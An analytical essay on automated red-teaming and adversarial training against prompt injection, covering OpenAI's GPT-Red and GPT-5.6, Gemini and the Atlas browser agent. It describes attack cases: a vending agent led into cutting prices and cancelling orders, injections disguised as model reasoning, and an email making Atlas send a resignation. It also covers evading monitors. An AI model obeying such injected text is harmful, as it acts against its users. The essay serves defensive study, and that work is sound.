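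GPT-Red also worked outside the competition. Andon Labs had built an AI agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red did about as well as an untrained GPT-5.5 on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

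This is a big change from earlier automated red-teamers, which often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work, according to an OpenAI post on the company's previous research.

### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against defenders that didn't include GPT-5.6. It then had GPT-Red generate a large set of injections and mixed these into GPT-5.6's training. It had done the same with weaker versions of GPT-Red for each production model since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

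That makes four or five rounds in about six months, or one every five to seven weeks. In each round OpenAI trained a stronger attacker and then a new model. The rounds were less frequent than in the twenty-round experiment, and the batches were much larger.

OpenAI therefore combines the two schedules that Redwood wanted to compare. GPT-Red's targets change continually while it trains, and the production model then gets a large collection of attacks from the finished GPT-Red. This could work well even if large batches of attacks against a fixed target tend to be repetitive, because GPT-Red has already had to learn many tactics against its changing targets. OpenAI hasn't described a test of this idea, such as training one copy of GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and another on attacks from an attacker that faced only fixed defenders.

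The best evidence of how quickly a tactic stops working comes from attacks that disguise text as the model's own earlier reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red and other researchers found this tactic independently. It worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. For a set of these attacks, the paper reports that the share the model resists rose from 5.2% to 95.9%.

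That is a large improvement, but it happened over five releases. We don't know how many examples the models trained on or how much of the improvement came with the first update. The models may have learned as fast as Peng and colleagues saw with jailbreaks, or they may have needed hundreds of thousands of examples. About one attack in 25 in this set still succeeds.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists attack

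Results varied widely across the tests of GPT-5.6. In the table, a "direct" injection is a chat message that tries to override the developer's instructions. The other attacks use hidden injections unless noted otherwise. All the figures come from OpenAI.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded | Could the attacker respond to GPT-5.6? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% | Yes, by revising drafts |
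| GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% | Yes, by revising drafts |
| A collected set of direct injections disguised as the model's reasoning | About 4% | No |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and datasets kept out of training | From 11% to just under half | No |
| People's attacks from the competition, run again | 0%, after a correction | No |

The 0.05% failure rate, or one attack in 2,000, is the most impressive result but the least representative, because it covers only direct injections, and GPT-5.6 had trained on many attacks of this kind. The model failed about 80 times as often on the attacks disguised as reasoning, which are also direct injections, probably because they come from an attacker that specialised in one strong tactic.

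The fourth row reports a deliberately hard test. OpenAI measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. It also held back from training one dataset from each kind of task, along with every task that involved an agent writing code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best case. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which Wallace says can stop any model from reaching 100%. Training on weaker attacks gave a good deal of protection against stronger ones and against attacks on the coding tasks that had been held back. KataGo generalised much less well, though its attackers were free to keep searching for new attacks.

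GPT-5.6's perfect score against human attacks shows that it resists a varied set of attacks it hadn't trained on. This is useful because real attackers will often copy what has worked before. But people wrote these attacks against older models during the competition, and OpenAI reran them on GPT-5.6, so the score doesn't measure how well it resists people who can see its replies and try something else.

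GPT-Red's live attacks in the competition's scenarios are the closest thing to an adaptive test. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts their success rate at about 3.8% and notes that a sizeable number would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 3.8% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts and a 98% chance in 100. But the average could also come from a few scenarios that GPT-Red breaks almost every time and many that it never breaks. In that case, a hundred attempts on one of the safer scenarios would all fail. We can't tell from the published average which case is closer to the truth.

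OpenAI gave every model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 the same test, and the attack success rate fell with each new model. But the comparison favours GPT-5.6 in two ways. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5 but not against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while the earlier models had trained only on attacks from GPT-Red's weaker predecessors.

The Go experiments show how much this could matter, since the final defender nearly always beat the attacker it had trained on but lost most of its games to the next one. OpenAI's earlier models followed a similar pattern. Training against GPT-Red's predecessors had made them more robust, but GPT-Red could still reliably break all of them, up to and including GPT-5.5. We should therefore expect a successor to GPT-Red, trained against GPT-5.6, to succeed more than 3.8% of the time. From the size of the increase, we could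 tell whether attacks are becoming harder to find or each model has mostly learned to resist one particular attacker.

### Loss of usefulness

A model that does less is easier to defend, so gains in robustness could come from lost capabilities. OpenAI reports that normal capabilities "remain unaffected", based on general tests and on tasks designed to catch unnecessary refusals, but it doesn't give the scores. The training method offers some support for this claim, since a defender receives its reward only if it also completes the user's task, which makes refusing a poor strategy.

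Training against prompt injection may also reduce usefulness less than training against jailbreaks. When Anthropic retrained its classifiers against jailbreaks, they blocked more harmless questions about biology and more ordinary coding requests. Jailbreakers and honest users can ask for much the same information. But an injected instruction usually comes from someone who has no right to give the agent orders, so the agent can ignore it and still do everything the user wanted. This is harder when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as the setup steps for software. Scores on tasks like these would measure lost usefulness better than general exams do, and I know of no reason why OpenAI couldn't publish them.

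### Gemini

Google DeepMind reported a similar effort a year earlier. Shi and colleagues describe automated attack programs that the company runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The programs adapt to the model they are attacking. Google DeepMind then trained Gemini on injections the programs had found.

Although the attacks were continuous, the improved resistance reached users with a new generation of the model, Gemini 2.5. The interval between updates was therefore closer to that of OpenAI's production models than to anything Redwood proposed.

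The defense was much less effective against attackers who could adapt, so testing it only on old attacks would have made the problem look mostly solved. The success rate of old attacks fell from 92% to 18%, a relative reduction of about 80%. For adaptive attacks, the average relative reduction was only about 47%, and one attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The average understates the risk, because a real attacker who knows several methods can choose the one that works best.

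Shi and colleagues deserve credit for publishing both results. The gain on old attacks still has some value against people who copy those attacks. They also report that such training need not noticeably reduce a model's usefulness.

The public competition later tested the same generation of models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models, at 8.5% of attempts. The competition didn't include an earlier Gemini model for comparison, so this result doesn't show that the training failed. The rates are also hard to compare between models, because participants chose which ones to attack and a small number of skilled participants had a large influence on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of three models that ran with reasoning switched on. Still, an adversarially trained model was easier to break than several others, so the training can't have been what mainly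 determined robustness.

### The Atlas browser agent

The agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can read pages, click and type for the user, which exposes it to hostile text in emails, shared documents and any website it visits. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning, about seven months before it announced GPT-Red.

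This attacker also sends each draft to a simulator before choosing one, to see what the browser agent would do and how it would reason. Users can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outsiders. This partly answers the worry that a developer will always learn of attacks too late. But the advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because an outsider needs to find only one serious weakness, while the company has to find most of them.

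In one of the attacks it found, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While looking through the inbox, the agent reads a hostile email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. Other attacks take tens or hundreds of steps. Some of the strategies hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in reports from outside the company.

When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on it, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, OpenAI had released one such retrained model to all Atlas users. Anthropic's process for fixing jailbreaks usually starts when someone reports one. The Atlas process is meant to start earlier, although OpenAI can also include tactics it sees real attackers using.

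In principle this is close to what Redwood proposed, with each new tactic triggering an update. But OpenAI doesn't say how often updates happen, how many attacks go into each one, or how often attacks succeeded before and after each update. We can't tell whether the attacker then had to find a new tactic or could make the old one work again with a few changes.

| Programme | How it finds new attacks | When the model changes | Result against adaptive attacks |
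|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | An attacker trains against many defenders | With each production model since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 | Under 4% succeed on GPT-5.6, without retraining the attacker |
| Gemini | A set of attack programs runs continuously | With a new generation of the model | Success down by about 47% on average, but one attack still at 94.6% |
| Atlas | An attacker trains with a simulator of the agent | After a new class of attack, at no stated interval | No figures |

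### The case against, and the companies' reply

The main criticism of such programmes is that defences which pass fixed tests tend to fail once an attacker can adapt. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, with success rates of 96% to 100%, to break three published defences that relied on training with previously collected attacks. Their attacks also got past combinations of several safeguards.

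The companies largely accept this. Wallace cites the same work as a reason to build GPT-Red, arguing that models quickly overfit to the limited attacks that people or simple programs supply. Milad Nasr himself helped develop GPT-Red. The critics had also pointed out that adversarial training has worked better for image classifiers when the attacks adapt during training, and in self-play the attacks adapt to the defenders that take part. GPT-5.6 may not have gotten the same benefit, because it seems to have trained on attacks that GPT-Red had already written. If OpenAI had included GPT-5.6 in the self-play, GPT-Red could have kept looking for new weaknesses as the model improved. That would have taken more computation, and the company may have had other reasons for keeping the two training runs separate.

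None of the companies claims to have solved the problem. Wallace calls robustness "far from solved". In its account of Atlas, OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and expects it will never go away completely. It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google DeepMind (2025) says these attacks call for constant vigilance and several layers of defence.

The argument for layered defenses is reasonable, and it means that tests of a model alone exaggerate the danger to users. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 left out the safeguards that surround the model in its products. If 4% of attacks get past the model and a separate monitor misses a quarter of those, only 1% succeed, provided the attacker ignores the monitor. An attacker who can test against both will look for attacks that get past both, and the success rate could then be well above 1%.

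Some layers of defence don't depend on recognising an attack. Atlas asks the user to confirm certain actions, such as a purchase or an email, before it takes them. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when it doesn't need them. Even an injection that completely fools the agent can't send money from an account the agent can't reach. Confirmation requests would also make it harder to hide an attack from the user, as the winning attacks in the competition did, because the agent would have to show the user each serious action first. However, users may approve requests without reading them, especially if the agent asks often.
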